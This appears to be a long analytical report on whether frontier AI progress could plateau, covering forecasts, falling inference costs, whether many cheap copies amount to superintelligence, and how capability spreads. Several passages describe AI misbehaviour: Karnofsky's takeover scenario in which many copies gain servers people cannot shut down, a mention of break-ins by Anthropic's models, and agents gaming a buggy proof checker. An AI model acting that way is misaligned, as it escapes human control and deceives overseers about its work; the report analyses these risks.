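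Measurement flaws probably do not explain the acceleration. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and that possible bias remains untested. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the recent acceleration took place well above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly evenly with task length.

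Progress on real work may be slower than the benchmark suggests. Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that AI in general is progressing as fast as the benchmark's doubling time implies.

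For a plateau, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. The acceleration may be a one-off caused by the growth of reasoning training, which began with a small share of developers' compute and so could grow much faster than total compute until its share was large. If most of the gain came from this shift, the old link between compute and progress should return once the shift is complete, and the Whitfill model could then work well. If the gain came mainly from AI doing research, the link will not hold for as long as AI keeps getting better at research.

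### How large a shortage would cause a plateau

The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how far growth would have to fall. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, methods have improved about threefold a year, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year. The table assumes that the index will keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In the middle column, methods keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute growth. In the last column, their improvement slows in step with compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

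| Growth in compute per year | Index points per year if methods keep their pace | Index points per year if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as in recent years | 14 | 14 |
| 1.5-fold: spending rises 14% a year and chips get 30% better value | 8.5 | 4 |
| 1.3-fold: spending is flat and chips get 30% better value | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| None | 6 | 0 |

A plateau of one or two points a year appears only near the bottom of the last column. It would require methods to depend almost entirely on compute, and either spending to shrink or chips to stop improving. A slowdown could happen much more easily. If spending follows the forecasts that the European Central Bank cites, progress would fall to between 4 and 8.5 points a year. People would certainly notice that, but even the low end is not far below the 6 points a year of the period before reasoning models.

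Epoch AI reaches a similar view and sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029. A company with a flat budget still adds chips every year, buys better ones each time and can train new models on the ones it has. Progress could be faster than estimated if AI researchers improve methods much more than threefold a year, or slower if a lasting limit in the methods keeps the index flat no matter how many chips people buy.

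### What forecasters expect

Cotra made one of the few recent forecasts that gave a probability of slow progress. In January she gave a 20% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be below about 15 hours, which would have been slower than the trend since 2019. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and the time horizon reported in November, a working week, is at the top of her 15-to-40-hour range.

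The newest forecasts from people who study AI timelines full time leave even less room for a plateau. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As late as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress on the team, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

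The team moved its dates forward by more than a year in under three months, largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. That is a large change to base mostly on one heavily redacted study of one company. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so it leaves out one of the main ways a plateau could happen. It is better read as a sign that informed people think technical limits are unlikely to constrain progress in 2027 than as an estimate of the chance of a plateau by 2030.

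Predictions of an early stall have done badly. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute. The fitted curve flattened near 95%, and Shukla concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI. But scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, even if ability keeps improving. Shukla also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues had measured that exponent for model size. Shukla correctly expected gains from reasoning at inference and better post-training, and in 2026 such gains helped models do things that MMLU-Pro cannot measure.

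Even forecasters who expected progress to continue underestimated it. *AI in 2030* gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, but AI was proving major theorems about a year later.

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Some people expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by the summer of 2025. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this had not happened, and that progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate despite much larger training runs. Within seven months Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours, so anyone who had taken the disappointment over GPT-5 for the start of a plateau would have been wrong. Unlike the limits in those earlier warnings, most of the limits on chips, power and borrowing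 are not expected to constrain progress until 2028 or later, so AI's strong year in 2026 is weak evidence about whether they will.

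## Whether costs would keep falling after the frontier stalled

The plateau scenario assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper after the best systems stop improving. Nobody has seen this happen, because every measurement of AI prices comes from years when the best systems were improving quickly. Whether prices would keep falling during a stall depends on what has made them fall until now.

### How fast prices have fallen

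AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. The price per token doesn't reliably indicate the cost of a result, because recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, using archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They left out any model that cost more and scored worse than an earlier one, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell.

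The cost of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. The estimates are rough. The 90% confidence interval for the science questions runs from 2.4 to 11.5. The interval for software engineering is based on only 13 data points and includes no fall at all.

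Epoch AI's figure is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

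These two results are broadly consistent. Both track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and a 13-fold annual fall lies well inside the range that Gundlach and colleagues give for mathematics. Epoch's data cover a longer period and a different mix of tests, with costs falling by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics but 7 to 10 in games such as chess. Epoch AI's older estimate, from 2025, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. It used prices per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models need, and it drew on far fewer models.

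A buyer gets the full 13-fold fall only by switching every time a cheaper model appears. Prices across the market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of several hundred models from their benchmark scores and compared it with their list prices. It found that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gave more weight to the models people use most on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly all the big developers, and found a fall of 71% a year.

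| What the estimate follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| List price per token at a given capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| The same, weighted by use on one marketplace | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Cost of a given benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score, five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

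Zhu also tried to measure how the price of a completed task had changed, but could not tell whether it had fallen or risen. This does not refute Epoch's result, because the only token counts available came from summer 2026 and covered just 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

Both market-wide studies found that nearly all of the fall in costs came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In Zhu's data, the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, they rose by about 11% a year after weighting by use, because two popular models went up in price once customers had adopted them. Half of the decline in Zhu's index took place in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5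 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all, although the frontier kept advancing.

### What made AI cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of falling prices by looking at open-weight models on their own. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so sellers cannot charge much more than it costs to run. A fall in its price therefore mostly reflects a fall in cost. They estimate that better hardware cuts the cost of computing by 30% a year, or about 1.4-fold. After dividing that out, they attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to algorithmic progress. The difference between how fast prices fall for open-weight models and for all models gives a rough measure of the effect of competition.

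| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition and anything else that separates closed from open models | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress is a residual here, so it covers things as different as better training data, distillation and more efficient serving of models to customers. The competition row is the least certain because its estimate doubles from one benchmark to the other. It may also include subsidies. In a comment on the summary by Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr points out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so some of the fall in prices may not reflect cheaper technology. That part of the fall could reverse if a stall made investors less patient.

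### What could continue during a stall

Hardware progress depends least on a moving frontier, because chipmakers would still have customers who need chips to run existing models. The 1.4-fold figure may even be too low for running AI agents, which depends on memory and fast links between chips as well as raw calculation. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth in capacity for agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

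But customers pay the going rate for chips, which can rise even as chips improve, as it did in early 2026. According to a May estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A stall might ease the shortage, because companies that saw no point in another giant training run could use the chips it would have required to serve customers.

In distillation, a large, strong model solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, and developers train a smaller model to imitate it. If the frontier stalled today, there would be no better models to learn from, but small models could keep catching up for some time because they have not yet absorbed everything the current large ones can do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that this progress has a limit, because a model below some number of parameters is probably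 too small to be a good general agent however well developers distil it. It also notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Measured price falls may therefore exaggerate how much cheaper dependable work has become.

Better serving methods don't require a new frontier model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. Engineers can also store a model's parameters with fewer digits, or arrange the work so that chips spend less time waiting for data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this kind of optimisation as a lot of work, with gains that always have a ceiling. If a chip does useful work 40% of the time, better scheduling can make it at most 2.5 times as productive.

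A stall's effect on efficiency research is harder to predict. Many efficient methods come from experiments that companies fund in the hope of building a stronger model, and those budgets would probably shrink in a long stall. But developers with about equally capable models would have to compete on cost, so they might spend more of the remaining budget on efficiency. AI could help with that work, as Narayanan's argument about self-improvement suggests. A stall caused by a shortage of compute would hold back price declines more than one caused by a limit in the methods, since it would leave fewer chips for experiments of any kind.

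Competition can squeeze out a profit margin only once. If a company charges $10 for work that costs it $4, rivals can force the price down 2.5-fold, but after that the price can fall only as fast as the cost. AI companies have also competed mainly by releasing better models, and have seldom fought the kind of price war that would be needed in a plateau. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of marketplace revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. They estimate that a 10% price cut would raise a typical model's share of use by only about 7%, so the seller would lose revenue. They warn that this probably understates how much buyers care about price, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. Buyers would surely care more about price if the models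 were otherwise alike.

The cost of an ability also falls more slowly as the ability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest scores only 1.7-fold. While the frontier advances, new abilities keep arriving, and their prices fall quickly at first. In a plateau no new ones would arrive, and after two years the prices of even the best abilities would be falling at the slower rate. Epoch's average of 13-fold a year is therefore a poor forecast for a plateau, even if it describes the past correctly.

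### A task that costs $1 billion

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences in cost over several years. The table shows what a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost in six years under five assumptions. For hardware, it uses a 1.37-fold fall in cost each year, between the 1.4-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues and the 1.3-fold figure implied by chips that offer 30% more computing power per dollar each year.

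| What happens during the stall | Yearly fall | Cost after six years |
|---|---|---|
| No new models appear, and list prices drift down as slowly as they do now | 1.07-fold | $660 million |
| Only hardware improves | 1.37-fold | $150 million |
| Hardware improves, and algorithmic progress runs at half its recent pace | 2.4-fold | $5.6 million |
| Hardware and algorithms both keep roughly their recent pace | 4-fold | $244,000 |
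| Epoch's average rate continues | 13-fold | About $200 |

The top row is too pessimistic. Sellers have had little reason to cut the price of an old model while customers were leaving for new ones, and companies that host open-weight models could pass on any savings on hardware. The bottom row assumes that the premium on new abilities would keep disappearing even though there would be no new ones. That leaves a range from $244,000 to $150 million, a factor of about 600, mostly because of uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

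A constant rate is also unlikely. Suppose costs fell fourfold a year for two years while small models caught up with the best ones, and only hardware improved after that. The task would then cost about $18 million in the sixth year. A large company could easily afford that, but it is more than 70 times what the task would cost if the fourfold annual fall had continued. The two paths would be identical for the first two years, so an early fall in costs would be little help in predicting where they would end up.

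### The rising cost of the best systems

Each level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the best available result has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next small gain takes a hundred times as much computing, the record costs ten times as much as before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to have one version of o3 solve the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

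The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. Recent models have improved largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets feedback on its answers. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, but it has to pay for inference again each time someone uses the model.

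Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using a hundred times as much compute for inference raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times as much for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On these figures, training compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

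Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. Its main objection was that Ord looked only at the best models of their time, and so missed how quickly the cost of achieving the same result falls. On the FrontierMath benchmark, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

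That answers Ord if the frontier keeps moving, but it is a weaker answer for a plateau, because GPT-5.2 was a newer, stronger model working at low effort, while o4-mini was working at high effort. A stronger model often needs less reasoning to reach the same answer. If no stronger model arrives, developers lose this way of saving money and have to rely on training existing models to reason more briefly. Anthropic did this between two versions of Claude Sonnet, so it is possible, but a model can shorten its reasoning only so far before it makes more mistakes.

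Ord's figures also suggest that a completely flat frontier is less likely if costs fall as fast as the plateau scenario assumes. If costs fall fourfold a year, the same budget buys a hundred times as much inference after about three years and four months. In OpenAI's chart, a model that failed most of the mathematics problems solved most of them when given that much extra inference. Cheaper computing can therefore let people achieve more with an unchanged model, and frontier capability would stay flat only if extra reasoning had largely stopped helping. Extra reasoning soon stops helping on some tests, since a score cannot pass 100%, but there may be much more to gain on open problems in mathematics, where the recent successes sometimes took thousands of agents.

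### Today's abilities as a commodity

Genewein and colleagues call the result of falling costs "Cognitive Industrialization". They compare it with mechanical industrialisation, which replaced craft work with standard parts that buyers could get from several suppliers. A company that needed a codebase translated or drug candidates compared would similarly buy the work as a standard service and switch suppliers when another charged less. This would not require AI to do anything it cannot already do at great expense.

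Genewein and colleagues think some degree of this is highly plausible even if their figures are off by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only another five years, which would be enough to cut the cost of the $1 billion task to about $1 million. They also name several trends that could work against it. Much useful work may need larger models that cost more to run. Contests push up spending on both sides. If cheaper AI lets attackers search a company's software for flaws more often, the company has to search more often too, and its total bill may rise even as each search gets cheaper. Developers may use new computing capacity for research or simulations instead of selling it. Where a job still includes steps only people can do, those steps will limit the value of cheap AI.

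A plateau would partly solve the first problem, because no larger, better model would arrive to make today's models look inadequate. The contests would remain, and the human steps would last longer. A plateau would also give suppliers time to become interchangeable, which is hard while one of them releases something better every few weeks.

The timing would depend mostly on whether algorithmic progress continued after the stall. If costs fell fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. With better hardware alone, the same fall would take about 44 years. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 after five years at the faster rate and after 22 at the slower one, so industrialisation would start with ordinary work and reach the great research projects last, if it reached them at all.

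## Whether many cheap copies would amount to superintelligence

If costs keep falling, people might get more and more out of AI for years after the best single model has stopped improving. The same budget would buy longer reasoning from an unchanged model and more copies of it, and new chips could make each copy faster.

Whether many cheap copies would amount to superintelligence depends on how much results improve with spending. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of what the user spends on a task, and notes that evaluators often report the score at the point where this curve levels off. In its original time-horizon study, METR gave models enough tokens to reach that point, so cheaper computing alone would not have raised their scores. If the curve never levels off, a model's score depends on how much is spent. Buying better results can be expensive. According to *The Scaling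 Series Discussion Thread*, which summarizes Toby Ord's essays, the cost of agents' work may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees could not work out calculus together, and one chimpanzee that thought a million times faster probably could not either.

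A plateau in single systems directly rules out only the third form, quality superintelligence. Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that split easily into parts, so they would not replace a smarter mind on every problem. But he argues that any of the three forms could eventually create the other two. If he is right, a plateau in quality would last only until the copies found a way past it.

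Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that also allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. If ordinary systems together outperformed tens of thousands of experts on virtually every task, they would meet this definition even if no single copy had improved.

### The case for collectives

Genewein and colleagues doubt that collectives of AIs would plateau near human level, because AI has advantages that grow with computing power. A company can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. The company can train one copy as a specialist, then run thousands of copies of that specialist for as long as it needs them. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters.

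AI organisations could also avoid some of the friction that slows human ones. A human chief executive cannot talk to 100,000 employees, so companies need layers of managers who summarise and sometimes distort what they pass on. An AI chief executive could talk to everyone directly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if millions or billions of AGIs each ran orders of magnitude faster than today, it would be hard to deny that this was the step to superintelligence, even if each remained at human level.

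That argument starts from AGI, which Genewein and colleagues do not think anyone has built yet. If the plateau began now, the copies would be superhuman at mathematics but weak at judgment, and they would all share that weakness. Human organisations compensate for individual weaknesses by hiring people with different strengths. Genewein and colleagues think human collective intelligence depends mainly on this diversity and on working in parallel, and they leave open how far copies of one language model can match it. Specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and most of the gains from using many agents come from working in parallel.

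### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs only as smart as people could take control from humanity if there were very many of them and they shared an aim that conflicted with humanity's.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if a model took 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, that computing power could run about 320 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, write software, recruit human allies and pay for more computers. Having no bodies would slow them down, but people could do physical work for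 them, and much military equipment works by remote control. Once the copies had their own servers that people could not easily shut down, they would be a rival population.

Karnofsky's calculation challenges the reassuring idea that humans would outnumber AIs of human ability. It assumes that human-level AI is cheap to run, which he could not have known in 2022. If a system needed $3,000 per task to reach human level, as one version of o3 did on visual puzzles, its owner could afford far fewer copies. A plateau with falling costs would remove that protection within a few years.

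The argument is weaker in assuming that the copies would share an aim. In a plateau, many companies and governments would run AI of similar ability, so hostile copies would face other copies as well as people. They would outnumber their opponents only if the same flaw affected most of the world's systems or if the flawed systems could hide their aims for a long time. Copies of one model could well share a flaw because they have the same parameters, but that does not guarantee that they would conspire. Anthropic found no sign of coordination in the four break-ins by its models. Having many copies therefore makes misalignment in human-level AI more dangerous, but not more likely.

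### How many agents the world could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

The hardware running GPT-5 can count as anywhere from about 100,000 to 80 million human workers, depending on the conversion. Epoch divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced each day by the number of tokens in a day of human work, which it estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. But on METR's tasks GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million. An older method compares the chips' computing power with a rough figure for the human brain and gives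 about 100,000 workers.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once worldwide. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component whose supply limits production of AI chips, to work out how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

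Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of frontier-model agents at 33 to 171 million. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and these could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

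The number of agents that can run depends as much on the choice of chip as on the choice of model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own figures of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip. If Li and Bye used a figure close to 57.5, they assumed about 33 million GB300 equivalents, each of which would run only one to five frontier agents. The table shows how much each assumption changes the count.

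| Assumption | Alternative | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use frontier models | They use DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 to 58 times as many |
| Chips are as good as the GB300 | They are as good as the H200 | 41 times fewer |
| Every chip runs agents | A fifth of them do | 5 times fewer |
| A day of human work equals 240,000 tokens | It equals 8 million tokens | 33 times fewer |
| Agents work nonstop | They work 40 hours a week | 4.2 times fewer worker equivalents |

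The count also depends on how fast each agent runs. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, counts how many agents a machine can sustain at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second each. At 20 tokens a second, an agent that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 used on METR's tasks would take 1.4 to 14 hours to do an hour of human work. At 180 tokens a second, it would take 9 to 93 minutes. Li and Bye acknowledge that they compare only hours, and that agents can be much faster than people but vary in quality.

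Running each copy faster leaves fewer chips for running more copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but would finish a long chain of reasoning in a fiftieth of the time.

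Even the low estimates imply far more copies than it would take to supply 100,000 person-years of expert work in a year, which is the low end of the bar for superintelligence. A developer would need about 24,000 agents running nonstop to supply that many hours, or about 340,000 if each agent took 14 hours to do an hour's work. The larger number is 1% of the lowest count for frontier models. So a shortage of copies is not what keeps current AI from being superintelligent, and the open question is whether more copies can make up for what each one lacks.

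### What ten thousand agents achieved

The most striking evidence that many copies of an AI can amount to superintelligence is OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The proof solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is roughly 880,000 agent-hours, or about 420 years of full-time work for one person.

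It is harder to tell how much of the success came from using so many agents, because OpenAI has published no comparison with a hundred agents or one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the central idea after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents showed that they could carry out a very hard plan, but not that they could have come up with it.

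Many copies can also cover a wider range of problems. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. A person would need a lifetime just to learn the background to so many problems, but copies can attempt them all at once because no attempt depends on another.

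Controlled studies of repeated attempts give a clearer picture, though with much weaker models. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model repeatedly try to fix real software faults. One attempt fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one worked for 56%, which beat the best single-attempt result of the time. The gain was limited because the model kept failing on the same faults. If every fault had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 27 attempts would have been enough to fix 99%.

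Brown and colleagues could count these successes because automatic tests showed which fixes worked. On problems without such tests, they picked the model's most common answer or used another model to choose one. These methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

Teams of AI agents that divide up the work have had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70%. Newer models may coordinate better, but these results show that the structure of the task can matter more than the number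 of agents.

### Where extra copies stop helping

*Agents running in parallel get there faster* argues that cheaper inference makes it worthwhile to use far more tokens, and that parallel agents can do so without making the user wait much longer. It also acknowledges that dividing a task among agents is difficult. If 1% of a job has to happen in strict order, adding copies can make the job at most 100 times as fast. Making each copy faster can shorten the time that 1% takes.

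Research teams can also duplicate each other's work, a problem that Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* by comparing research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to find the same ideas promising.

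Brute-force search also gains little from extra copies when there is no way to tell whether a partial solution is correct. Suppose a proof requires a long chain of choices with ten plausible options at each step, and only the finished proof shows whether the choices were right. A thousand times as many agents could search only three steps deeper. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails even in chess, where programs improved by learning which moves to ignore. At a plateau, each copy's skill at ruling out options would stay fixed unless the copies could improve it by practice.

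Shared errors can make a vote among copies wrong even when every copy gives an answer. Suppose 40% of copies reach the right answer to a question and 50% make the same mistake. A vote among ten copies may be right by luck, but a vote among a million will almost certainly be wrong. People in a crowd often make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

Agents sometimes learn bad habits from one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick for problems they had not solved. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Their behaviour is encouraging because it shows that agents can disagree about what to do,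 but they had no power to stop the cheats. Adding agents would have produced more false proofs until someone fixed the checker.

Many copies of an AI can propose physical experiments but still have to wait for the results. Genewein and colleagues give chemical reaction rates as one limit on testing new ideas, and note that computers cannot simulate new organisms precisely over long periods. If a drug programme takes two years of design and eight years of trials, instant design would shorten it by only a fifth. Copies can help by choosing better drugs to test, and several trials can run at once, but neither shortens a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

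It is hardest to judge whether many copies could form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They still suggest that a collective might reach superintelligence even if this limit kept every member at human level. A society of human-level minds did get from Newton's predecessors to Einstein, which gives their suggestion some support. But some people in that society could form new concepts, and if no copy can, a million copies will only explore the old concepts more thoroughly.

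| Task | How much more copies help | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a large program for security flaws | A great deal | Each copy can take a different part, and a test shows whether a flaw is real |
| Reading millions of private messages | A great deal | Each message is a separate job, although errors are hard to catch |
| Proving a stated theorem | Often a great deal | Copies can try many approaches, and a proof checker rejects bad ones |
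| Choosing which drugs to test | Considerably | Copies can compare many candidates, but only a trial can confirm the choice |
| Forecasting an election | A little | Votes cancel random errors but not shared ones |
| Planning a long project whose steps depend on one another | A little, and sometimes they do harm | Splitting the plan loses information |
| Running a five-year drug trial | Hardly at all | Patients' bodies set the pace |
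| Founding a new field of science | Unknown | Nobody knows whether any copy can form the concepts it needs |

Cheap copies would therefore improve AI's capabilities much more in some fields than in others. They could outperform any human organisation at finding software flaws or proving theorems, and anyone looking only at those fields would see no plateau. They would still not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all tasks, because the lower rows of the table include much of what governments, companies and scientists do.

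How much extra copies would help end the plateau depends on the kind of research needed. A new way to make chips work more efficiently is easy to test, so thousands of copies could search for one. New training methods need large experiments, so even if copies proposed a thousand methods, they would have to wait for computers to test them. If the plateau came from a missing concept, such as a different way to learn about the physical world, more copies would help only if at least one could think of it and the others could recognise that it was right.

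## Whether cheap capability would spread or stay with the largest spenders

Running many copies of an AI costs money, so rich companies and governments will always be able to run more of them than anyone else. Whether they would also keep the best models to themselves depends on how falling costs change what large and small spenders can each afford.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people and organisations can afford to train a model with a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount every year gets a better model each time.

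The performance effect normally gives the largest spenders a head start on new dangers. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and training costs fall fourfold a year. A company with $1 million can train such a model after five years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after a little over eight. But after five years, the leader's $1 billion buys a thousand times as much effective compute as it did at the start. If each tenfold increase adds about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leader is then 42 points ahead of the company, close to the 48-point gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2. By then the leader has had five years to study the danger and has a far stronger model to help defend against it.

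In a plateau the leader loses that advantage. Pilz and colleagues show that a ceiling on performance weakens the performance effect for whoever reaches it first but leaves the access effect unchanged. After five years, the company with $1 million has a model as good as the leader's. The leader can no longer use a better model to find the flaws that weaker models will exploit. It also no longer sees early what other people's models will be able to do. Developers sometimes miss a dangerous ability in their own models, and once many people have equally good models, any of them may discover it first.

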